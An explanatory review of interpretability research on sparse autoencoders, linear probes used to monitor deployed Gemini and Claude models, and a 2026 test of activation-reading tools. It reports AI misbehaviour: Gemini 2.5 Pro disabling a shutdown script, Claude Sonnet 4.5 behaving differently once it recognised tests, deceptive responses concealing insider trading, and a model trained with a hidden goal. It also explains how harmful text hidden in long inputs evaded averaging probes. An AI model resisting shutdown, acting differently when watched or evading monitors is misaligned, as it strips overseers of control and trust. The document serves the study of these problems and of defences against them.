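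They suspected that the SAEs had an unfair disadvantage because these SAEs, which came from the team's own public collection, Gemma Scope, had not been trained on the model's replies in conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training SAEs from scratch on conversations gave similar results, and so did resetting some latents before fine-tuning or adding the harmful requests to the SAE's training data. These attempts make the failure more credible because they rule out several fixable mistakes that could have caused it.

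Because the linear probe scored 0.999, this test could not have shown an SAE probe to be meaningfully better. Smith and colleagues would have found even a near-tie encouraging if the SAE probe had worked in a substantially different way. The harder tasks in the other study left more room for improvement, but SAE probes did not outperform linear probes there either.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

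A probe on a few SAE latents might fail only because it uses so few. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations and compared it with a linear probe on the original activations. Using the reconstruction lowered the score by just 0.0018 on new examples of the same kind, but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set, where the probe ranked about 50 in 1,000 pairs wrongly instead of one.

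This probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so the small number of latents cannot explain the loss. The SAE must have removed or distorted something that the ordinary linear probe relies on for unfamiliar requests. Tests on familiar requests would have missed this, because the reconstruction still contained enough information to classify them. Fine-tuning reduced the OOD loss by less than a fifth, to 0.039, so most of its benefit for the few-latent probes probably came from concentrating the concept in fewer latents rather than preserving more information.

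Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the poor results and guessed that more than one applies.

| Possible explanation | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE might not help |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts imprecisely | Better SAEs might help |
| The SAE has no latents for some relevant concepts | Better SAEs might help |
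| Spurious correlations have latents too | Removing those latents might help |

The reconstruction test fits the explanations in the middle two rows, since an SAE with missing or imprecise latents would reconstruct the activations badly. Kantamneni and colleagues gained little from removing spurious latents, but their tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence against the last explanation. Neither experiment rules out the first. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so the labels may reflect their writers' judgement more than any concept in the model, though it would then be surprising that the linear probe worked so well on requests from other datasets.

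### Flaws in the data

SAEs did help the DeepMind team find faults in its own dataset. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed active on question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the Alpaca data contained questions, while every harmful request was an instruction. A detector could therefore have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences. They doubt they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone without reading through the data.

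The clean-up complicates the comparison because it also helped the linear probe, which outperformed the SAE. Trained on the original data, the probe would presumably have learned to use the question marks and done worse on the OOD set. Some of its success is therefore due to the SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience, but then asked whether they had needed the SAE. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, an SAE latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running the linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. Smith and colleagues expect that this use of a probe would have worked for them too.

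The team also found a latent for ungrammatical text that exposed mistakes in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences that linguists labelled as grammatical or not. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. Logistic regression found many of the same mistakes, but the single latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because any classifier that fits the labels less closely does better on those sentences. A classifier that reproduced the faulty labels perfectly would score 0% on them, while a coin flip would score 50%. Over all the sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate.

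Bricken and colleagues provide the strongest example of a flaw that latents revealed. In their classifier, a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit for an abstract, counted as evidence that a request was harmless. When they appended such instructions to 300 harmful requests, both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier judged almost all of them harmless. Phrases the team found by looking at individual raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", fooled the classifiers far less often. But Bricken and colleagues did not run the whole linear probe on ordinary text, the method that worked for Kantamneni and colleagues.

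The counterfactual value of SAEs for finding flaws in data may therefore be mostly the time they save. Neuronpedia, a public website, already has descriptions of many latents. Latents can also separate several patterns in a dataset, whereas a linear probe's highest-scoring passages may reveal only the dominant one.

### Deception, steering and unlearning

Three other groups tested SAEs on different tasks around the same time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deceptive responses from Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the comparison and reports that logistic regression was better than SAE probes at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text. Apollo's linear probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

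Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. They used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each, and two Gemma 2 models. To steer towards a concept, they added a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

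| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

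Choosing the latent with labelled examples raises the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad descriptions explain much of the poor result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions often miss abstract concepts. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even with the better choice of latent, the SAE barely outperformed counting words.

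Better descriptions did not fix the SAEs' poor steering, and labelled examples made no real difference to it. But the linear probe scored lower than either SAE method. A direction that is good for detecting a concept is evidently not always good for producing it, so the linear probes' advantage over SAEs does not extend to steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also dispute the SAE scores. When they used supervision to select and label latents, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in the original benchmark. But their method requires labels, and not needing them is one of the main attractions of SAEs.

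The earliest of these studies also has the most mixed results. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make small Gemma models forget hazardous biology by clamping certain biology latents, which means setting them to a fixed negative value whenever they became active. They tested this on multiple-choice questions, keeping only those that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses.

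In one example, a latent for evolution and natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to zero changed nothing, but setting it to about −20 made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one with over 99% probability. With ten or more latents, the method removed about as much knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method. It damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as geography more than fine-tuning did, but increased the model's loss on general text less.

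Both Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues cite this as a negative result. That is fair as a judgement on whether to use the method, since Farrell and colleagues themselves say that it needs a large change to succeed. But the result is less decisive than the negative results in probing, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) later claimed that a conditional form of clamping does work.

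### Why one failure was not enough

Smith and colleagues wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because it is not yet clear which tasks suit SAEs. A single failure or success may just reflect the choice of task, and even several successes might not justify training SAEs. Most of the successes with clear comparisons to baselines were on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns in code. The overall pattern worried the team, because if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find important tasks on which they beat the baselines.

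A pattern of failures is stronger evidence than any one failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that useful SAEs would beat the baseline on one task in four, and useless ones, by luck, on one in 20. A single failure lowers the probability that SAEs are useful from 0.50 to only 0.44. Five independent failures lower it to 0.23, about the break-even point in the earlier worked example.

The real failures were not independent, however. Smith, Kantamneni, Wu and their colleagues all relied on Gemma Scope for their main results, and Farrell and colleagues used it for part of theirs, so a defect in those SAEs could have affected all four studies. The teams also overlapped. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, and Arthur Conmy worked on the DeepMind study and the one on unlearning. The best evidence against a shared defect as the explanation comes from Llama models,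 where Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments with SAEs from another group and Apollo ran its deception probes. Together, the five studies are therefore stronger evidence than a single failure but weaker evidence than five independent ones.

### What the tests rule out

Researchers using the SAEs available in early 2025 could not expect a few latents to detect a known property more reliably than a linear probe. The evidence for this is good because it covers more than 100 tasks, several difficult conditions and two families of models. The evidence is much weaker for steering and unlearning, where results depended on how researchers chose the latents and which side effects they measured.

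None of the studies directly tested whether SAEs can discover concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The question-mark latent is a small example of such a discovery, though it revealed something about the data rather than the model.

Kantamneni and colleagues, like Marks, think that even a perfect SAE might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models that play board games, for which researchers already know the relevant concepts, such as which piece is on which square. If probes built on those known concepts also failed to beat ordinary linear probes, probing would be a poor way to judge SAEs, and the 2025 results would be weaker evidence of their quality. If the probes built on known concepts won easily, the problem would be the SAEs that researchers had trained so far.

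## What researchers did after the sparse autoencoder results

In March 2025, without waiting for tests on board-game models, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they would do less research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). At least in the short term, they would explore three other topics: comparing models to see what a round of training had changed, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

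The team kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for investigating unexplained behaviour. It said it might return to SAE research if it saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or significant progress on the method's core problems. It thought researchers who stayed with SAEs should stop competing for slightly better trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction error, and instead take a known flaw, find its cause and check that a change removes it.

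Smith and colleagues also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Investing so much had made most sense when SAEs still seemed like they might transform the rest of interpretability, which now seemed less likely. This claim is about how many people should work on SAEs, so it could be right even if SAEs are useful.

### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change of direction by the Google DeepMind team. The team had given up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and wanted more researchers, though not all, to do the same.

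Under the new approach, a project starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. Since future models are not available, researchers choose a proxy task, which is objective, uses a current model and tracks progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. They develop something more elaborate only if these fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but they set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

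In the main example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, and the rate had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt indicating a test and on one indicating a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. A possible confound is that the difference also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts this.

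SAEs did no better than this simple method, and the team writes that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and felt it learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, when it mostly measured reconstruction and sparsity. It learned far more from practical tasks such as probing, and thinks that without those tasks it would have struggled to reach its view of SAEs with any confidence.

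The SAE results were only one reason for the December announcement. Google DeepMind also cites slow progress on reverse-engineering in general, and says newer models show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested. It credits Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt and others outside the team with making the same arguments earlier. The argument it now considers strongest is that the new approach seems to have more impact. The team might therefore have moved in this direction even if SAEs had done somewhat better.

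A commenter on the announcement objected that people can rarely say in advance how an important discovery will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it. But it expects that too many researchers will choose such work anyway because they enjoy it. If the commenter is right, the pivot could prevent some discoveries, and no proxy task would show the loss because nobody had planned those discoveries.

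In one published example of the team's work after March, researchers it supervised compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The researchers then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that the base model could already backtrack, but not reliably at the right times.

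Another investigation, which needed no access to activations, examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

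### Probes on deployed models

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues also found that linear probes worked surprisingly well. They expected that companies could use the probes to monitor advanced models cheaply, and within a year Google DeepMind and Anthropic were both doing so.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request instead can double the cost of running the service. A probe is cheaper because it uses activations that the model has to compute anyway.

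The researchers' main difficulty was with long inputs. Training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much, so they trained on short requests, and ordinary probes then did poorly on long ones. Suppose a probe scores each token and averages the scores. A harmful passage of 50 tokens scores +4 per token, and other text scores −1. In a request of 100 tokens, the average is +1.5, and the probe flags the request. If someone hides the same passage in a document of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to about −1 and the probe misses it.

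The remedy was to use the highest score instead of the average. One new design learns several ways of scoring tokens, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results. The design the team selected moves a ten-token window along the text, computes a weighted average within each window and keeps the highest average. Either design would still give the hidden passage in the example a high score.

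The best probes classified the requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error fell further when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

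They also found weaknesses that the 2025 test could not have shown, because it left out very long jailbreaks to save time and included no attackers who adapted to the probe. The new probes did not significantly reduce the success of such attackers, and jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved.

Anthropic developed a similar system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it combines linear probes with separate classifiers, needs one-fortieth of the computation of the company's baseline classifier, and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic says a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which adds about 1% to the computation required. Fortune (February 2026) reported that the company was also deploying probes to flag possible misuse of Claude's cybersecurity abilities in real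 time.

The link between these systems and the SAE results is fairly strong at Google DeepMind. The Gemini paper shares four of its seven authors with the March 2025 report, and a fifth, Joshua Engels, had co-written the other probing study. The link is much weaker at Anthropic, which had already compared classifiers on raw activations with SAE classifiers in 2024. Any company that wants to screen every request also has a financial reason to try probes, so Google DeepMind would probably have tried them even without the SAE results, perhaps somewhat later.

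### Who kept working on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind itself released new SAEs in December 2025, three weeks after publishing its pragmatic vision. The collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models and also includes transcoders, a related tool that approximates what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. The release is consistent with keeping SAEs as a tool, but training them for a whole family of models takes a lot of work, so the team evidently did not redirect all its effort away from them.

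Other groups also continued to release SAEs. The website Neuronpedia lists Qwen Scope, a collection from Alibaba, along with SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss and for the Olmo 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models. All of these models came out after March 2025. Individual researchers made many of the SAEs, and one of them, David Chanin, made three of the releases. When individuals can afford to train SAEs, a large laboratory's decision to stop has less effect on other researchers.

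The site also shows that attention has spread to other tools. It now features several releases that are not SAEs, such as Anthropic's Jacobian Lens and natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. Kantamneni, the first author of the other probing study, is a lead author on the natural language autoencoder work. In November 2026 the site added 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models.

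*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda. In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat it as one of six orientations in the field, and they still devote a long section to SAEs, their variants and their flaws. In December 2025, the DeepMind team had the impression that most interpretability researchers had not adopted a pragmatic approach.

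The size of the shift outside the DeepMind team is unknown, because none of this evidence measures it. A list of releases includes only SAEs that somebody chose to publish, and one active person can account for several entries. A count of SAE papers before and after March 2025 would be better evidence, though papers appear months after the work and the count would include those that criticise SAEs.

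### Finding concepts and acting on them

Later work clarified which tasks the negative result applies to. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the December announcement, Nanda argues that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations when researchers do not know what is happening in a model, but perform worse than linear probes and simple steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Peng and colleagues had argued for the same distinction earlier in 2025.

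It makes sense to use probes for known concepts and SAEs for unknown ones. A linear probe can devote all its weights to one labelled concept, whereas an SAE has to divide its latents among everything that helps reconstruct the activations, so it will often represent any particular concept less well. But researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't identified.

Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were using SAEs to study why models make up facts when they found latents that seemed to be active on the names of people or things only if the model knew facts about them. Other latents seemed to be active only if it didn't. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The researchers had not been looking for latents that controlled refusals, so the effect was a real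 test of their interpretation.

SAEs have also been useful in practice audits. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. SAEs helped reveal it. But Google DeepMind points out that the researchers had access to a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so part of the task amounted to a sophisticated text search. An auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find.

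The evidence for discovery is also less rigorous than the evidence on probing. Researchers can compare two probing methods' scores on the same data, but a discovery is often a single success with no record of what another method would have found in the same time. Simpler methods can also make discoveries. The team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning. It also reports that the best method for extracting a model's secrets was to start the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue. SAEs may still be better than these methods at some kinds of discovery, but their success at finding concepts does not show that.

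The other half of the division, that SAEs are poor at acting on known concepts, has exceptions. Arad and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs steered much better when they chose latents by their effect on the model's output. A latent that is active on text about a concept does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. This helps explain why labelled examples had not improved SAE steering in the earlier comparison by Wu and colleagues, which used the labels to find latents that detected a concept.

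Fereidouni and colleagues tested how precisely SAEs can be used to remove a concept from a model. For example, they tried to make a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science fail on one category while still recognising the others. Their method uses how strongly a latent is active to estimate the probability that the text belongs to each category. If they are removing sports and a given level of activity means an 80% chance of sports, the method reduces the latent's activity by 80%. If that level is equally common in all four categories, the reduction is only 25%.

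Researchers compared partially suppressing SAE latents with partially suppressing individual activations of the original model. Suppressing latents was more precise in 38 of 40 comparisons with one method and in all 40 with another. When the researchers switched units off completely, the latents were more precise in only 19 of 40, so the advantage depends on partial suppression. Individual activations are also a fairly weak baseline, because they usually mix several concepts. A direction learned from labelled examples would have been a stronger one.

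Detection also has an exception. Google DeepMind mentions a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, although they did worse when all the data were in English. Similarly, Anthropic had earlier found that SAE classifiers had their largest advantage on translated requests. Detection across languages may be a strength of some SAEs, and it would be worth testing on many datasets against strong probes.

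### Two diagnoses from 2026

Smith and colleagues had found it extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones. Two papers from 2026 each trace poor results to a particular cause, which is a step towards making that distinction.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines a problem caused by the few extremely large activations that many language models produce at certain tokens. These activations can make most of the variance in a layer lie along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well will then explain nearly all the variance, even if it reconstructs everything else badly. For example, if 99% of the variance lies along one direction, an SAE that reconstructs that part perfectly but only half of the remainder explains 99.5% of the total. In a real case, SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the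 variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

The same activations also create latents that look important but are accidents of training. Suppose the SAE has to reconstruct the point (10, 0). It can use one latent that points along the first axis, with an activity of 10, or two latents that point 45 degrees to either side, each with an activity of about 7.1, so that their sideways parts cancel. A hard limit on the number of active latents doesn't favour the first solution as long as both fit within the limit. The penalty on total activity used in older SAEs does favour it, because the total is 10 instead of 14.1.

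If researchers switch off one of the two slanted latents, nothing cancels the sideways part of the other. The reconstruction becomes (5, 5) or (5, −5), and the model's predictions get worse. The latent therefore appears very important, even though another training run would have divided the direction among different latents.

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points. They took the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage and checked how many had a close match in another run.

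| Model | Variance along one direction | Matched, hard limit on active latents | Matched, penalty on total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

Their fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of important latents with a match in another run rose to between 73% and 99.5%. Reconstruction outside the dominant direction improved by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of latents had a match even with the fix, so a good part of the instability has some other cause.

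This flaw probably does not explain why SAE probes failed in 2025. Both probing studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B, the least affected model in the table. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, but that model's large activations occur mainly at the first token, and the probes used the last token. Better reconstruction might not have helped the probes anyway. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier study in which rescaling the activations before training improved SAE probes even though it made reconstruction less accurate.

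Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, address the failure on unfamiliar data more directly. They give two reasons an SAE could fail there. Its dictionary may contain the wrong directions, or its encoder, which chooses the active latents in a single step, may have learned which concepts usually occur together and so choose the wrong latents when concepts occur in new combinations.

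To separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, researchers created artificial data with known true directions. They then replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best few latents for each input separately. This procedure did not close the gap when it used the SAE's own dictionary, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations, when it used the true dictionary. The main problem was therefore the SAE's dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong.

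This supports one of the explanations Smith and colleagues considered, that SAEs learn the relevant concepts imprecisely. It also fits the earlier finding that SAEs with partly frozen, random dictionaries did nearly as well as fully trained ones. If training finds poor directions, freezing random ones instead should barely reduce performance.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that linear probes also have a theoretical weakness. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a method that searches for a sparse solution needs about 920 activations to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. A probe may therefore work on the combinations of concepts in its training data and fail on others. But the linear probes of 2025 did very well on unfamiliar requests, so this limit may matter little for a concept as prominent as harmful intent.

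The researchers also tested real models. On Pythia 70M, a very small language model, the slower procedure with a learned dictionary was the only method without labels that beat probing on the raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat SAEs on all eight datasets. These results are encouraging, but neither the SAEs nor the classical alternative learned good dictionaries when the number of concepts was large, and a language model may have a great many. The flaw may be fixable in principle, but nobody has yet shown how to fix it at the necessary scale. Running a new search for each input would also lose some of the efficiency that made probes attractive for monitoring.

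### What the SAE results were worth

The early 2025 results mainly showed that the SAEs then available were not a better way to detect known properties. Work by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggests that these SAEs failed largely because their dictionaries were poor. If so, the results are weak evidence about what a better dictionary could do.

The clearest evidence of who changed course comes from the two teams that ran the probing studies. The DeepMind report had eight authors, and at least four of them later worked on probes for Gemini. From the other team, Engels joined them and Kantamneni moved on to a different tool. Researchers are most likely to act on a disappointing result when it is their own, so these moves are a poor guide to how many readers also changed course.

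Much of the DeepMind team's shift would probably have happened without its own study, since the team already knew of the parallel findings on probing, steering and unlearning. If those findings would have led it to the same decision two months later, and all eight authors would have spent those months on SAEs, the study saved at most 16 researcher-months. The true figure is lower because some of the team kept working on SAEs for Gemma Scope 2.

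The parallel studies together were worth more. Had none of them been done, the next strong reason to change course might have been the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, in which simple steering succeeded and SAEs offered no advantage. That would have delayed the decision by about six months, or four researcher-years for eight people. Both delays are guesses, but the total depends more on how many people elsewhere changed their plans, and nobody knows whether that was 5 or 50. If 50 people moved half a year earlier because of the results, the total would rise to 29 researcher-years.

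The negative result on detecting known concepts has mostly held up, with possible exceptions for multilingual data and very small models. Steering is less settled, because Arad and colleagues showed that part of the problem was the choice of latents. Researchers who stopped using SAEs for steering because of the early scores may have given up too soon. The DeepMind team's shift away from SAEs looks like a good decision so far, because at least some of the redirected time went into probes that a company now uses.

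Other researchers have also reused parts of these studies. Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiment became part of SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues used probing tasks like those Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. The most valuable by-product may be a probe that learns which tokens matter, which Kantamneni and colleagues had built only as a fair baseline for SAEs. Kramár and colleagues credit them with introducing it and selected a modified version for detecting cyberattacks.

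## The 2026 test of tools that read a model's activations

On 21 August 2026, Kantamneni and three colleagues published a test of three tools that read a model's activations: a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools to examine its own models before release, and the fourth did the research in an Anthropic fellowship. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that none of the three tools made it easier to predict how changing a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

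All four had helped develop activation oracles and three had worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had good reason to want the tools to succeed.

### Finding the cause of an odd answer

The test assumes that a good explanation of a behaviour helps people predict when it would change. In one example, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, was explaining a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

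Perhaps the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. If so, renaming them should prevent it, while changes elsewhere in the script should make little difference.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |

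Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation with a pipeline they call CHIVE, which has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the 4,714 prompts in the main evaluation came from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it. The behaviour must occur in at least 30% of the answers.
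3. **Investigate.** Opus then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the model under study answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

Opus's explanations can still be wrong, so the researchers used the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers instead. They turned these effects into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They left out the results in between, which is sensible because with 30 answers per rate, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard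 error of about 13 points.

The false claims are hard to spot because Opus had thought each of those edits might matter. The researchers filtered out vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

### The three tools

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h*, after scaling it to the same length:

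*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and in others the oracle had to guess the text just before or after the activations. An auditor can then ask the oracle anything, such as whether the model represents a request as harmful.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but with a few sentences of text in place of the list of latents. One copy of the model, the verbaliser *V*, writes a description of an activation. Another, the reconstructor *R*, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to minimise

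‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on short texts that Claude Opus 4.5 generated about what a language model might be thinking about as it read a passage. The descriptions still contain many false details. For instance, an NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as citing a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and give individual details less weight.

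With the SAE, an auditor chooses some tokens and gets the 15 most active latents at each, along with their descriptions.

### No improvement on reading the transcript

In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the predictor. It read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the transcript. In the others, it could also use one of the tools up to five times. It could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

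The researchers repeated the test on Gemma with predictors from two other companies and measured the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

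No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools did not help Opus on Qwen3-8B either.

Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens the predictor could inspect. Across these settings, the tools changed Opus's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Another comparison in the paper, with about as many claims, had an interval of about ±0.02. If the intervals for the tools were similar, a benefit of 0.05 would be very unlikely, though one of 0.01 would still be possible.

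The researchers tried several ways to get the tools to work, but none helped. They revised the prompts by hand, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, and gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens.

### A concept without a cause

The predictor used the tools, and they often changed its answers. The NLA led it to reverse its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

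Karvonen and colleagues think the problem is that the tools describe the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connect them. They had a language model search the NLA's output for explicit statements that one caused the other, and it found them for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. For someone who knew nothing else, a hint would therefore raise the probability that a claim was true from 50% to 61% (47/77). But the predictor had already read the transcript, and adding the hints to its estimates improved the AUC by only 0.001.

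In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. The transcript alone suggested that the change would matter, because "xqc" appeared in it only as that default.

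The researchers do not know why the causal link is missing. The activations may not contain it, in which case an auditor would need to study the model's weights or circuits. Or they may contain it but current tools fail to report it, in which case better training could help. A reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggested that many of the behaviours might simply reflect correlations in the training data, leaving little processing for a tool to detect.

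### Why similar tools did well in auditing games

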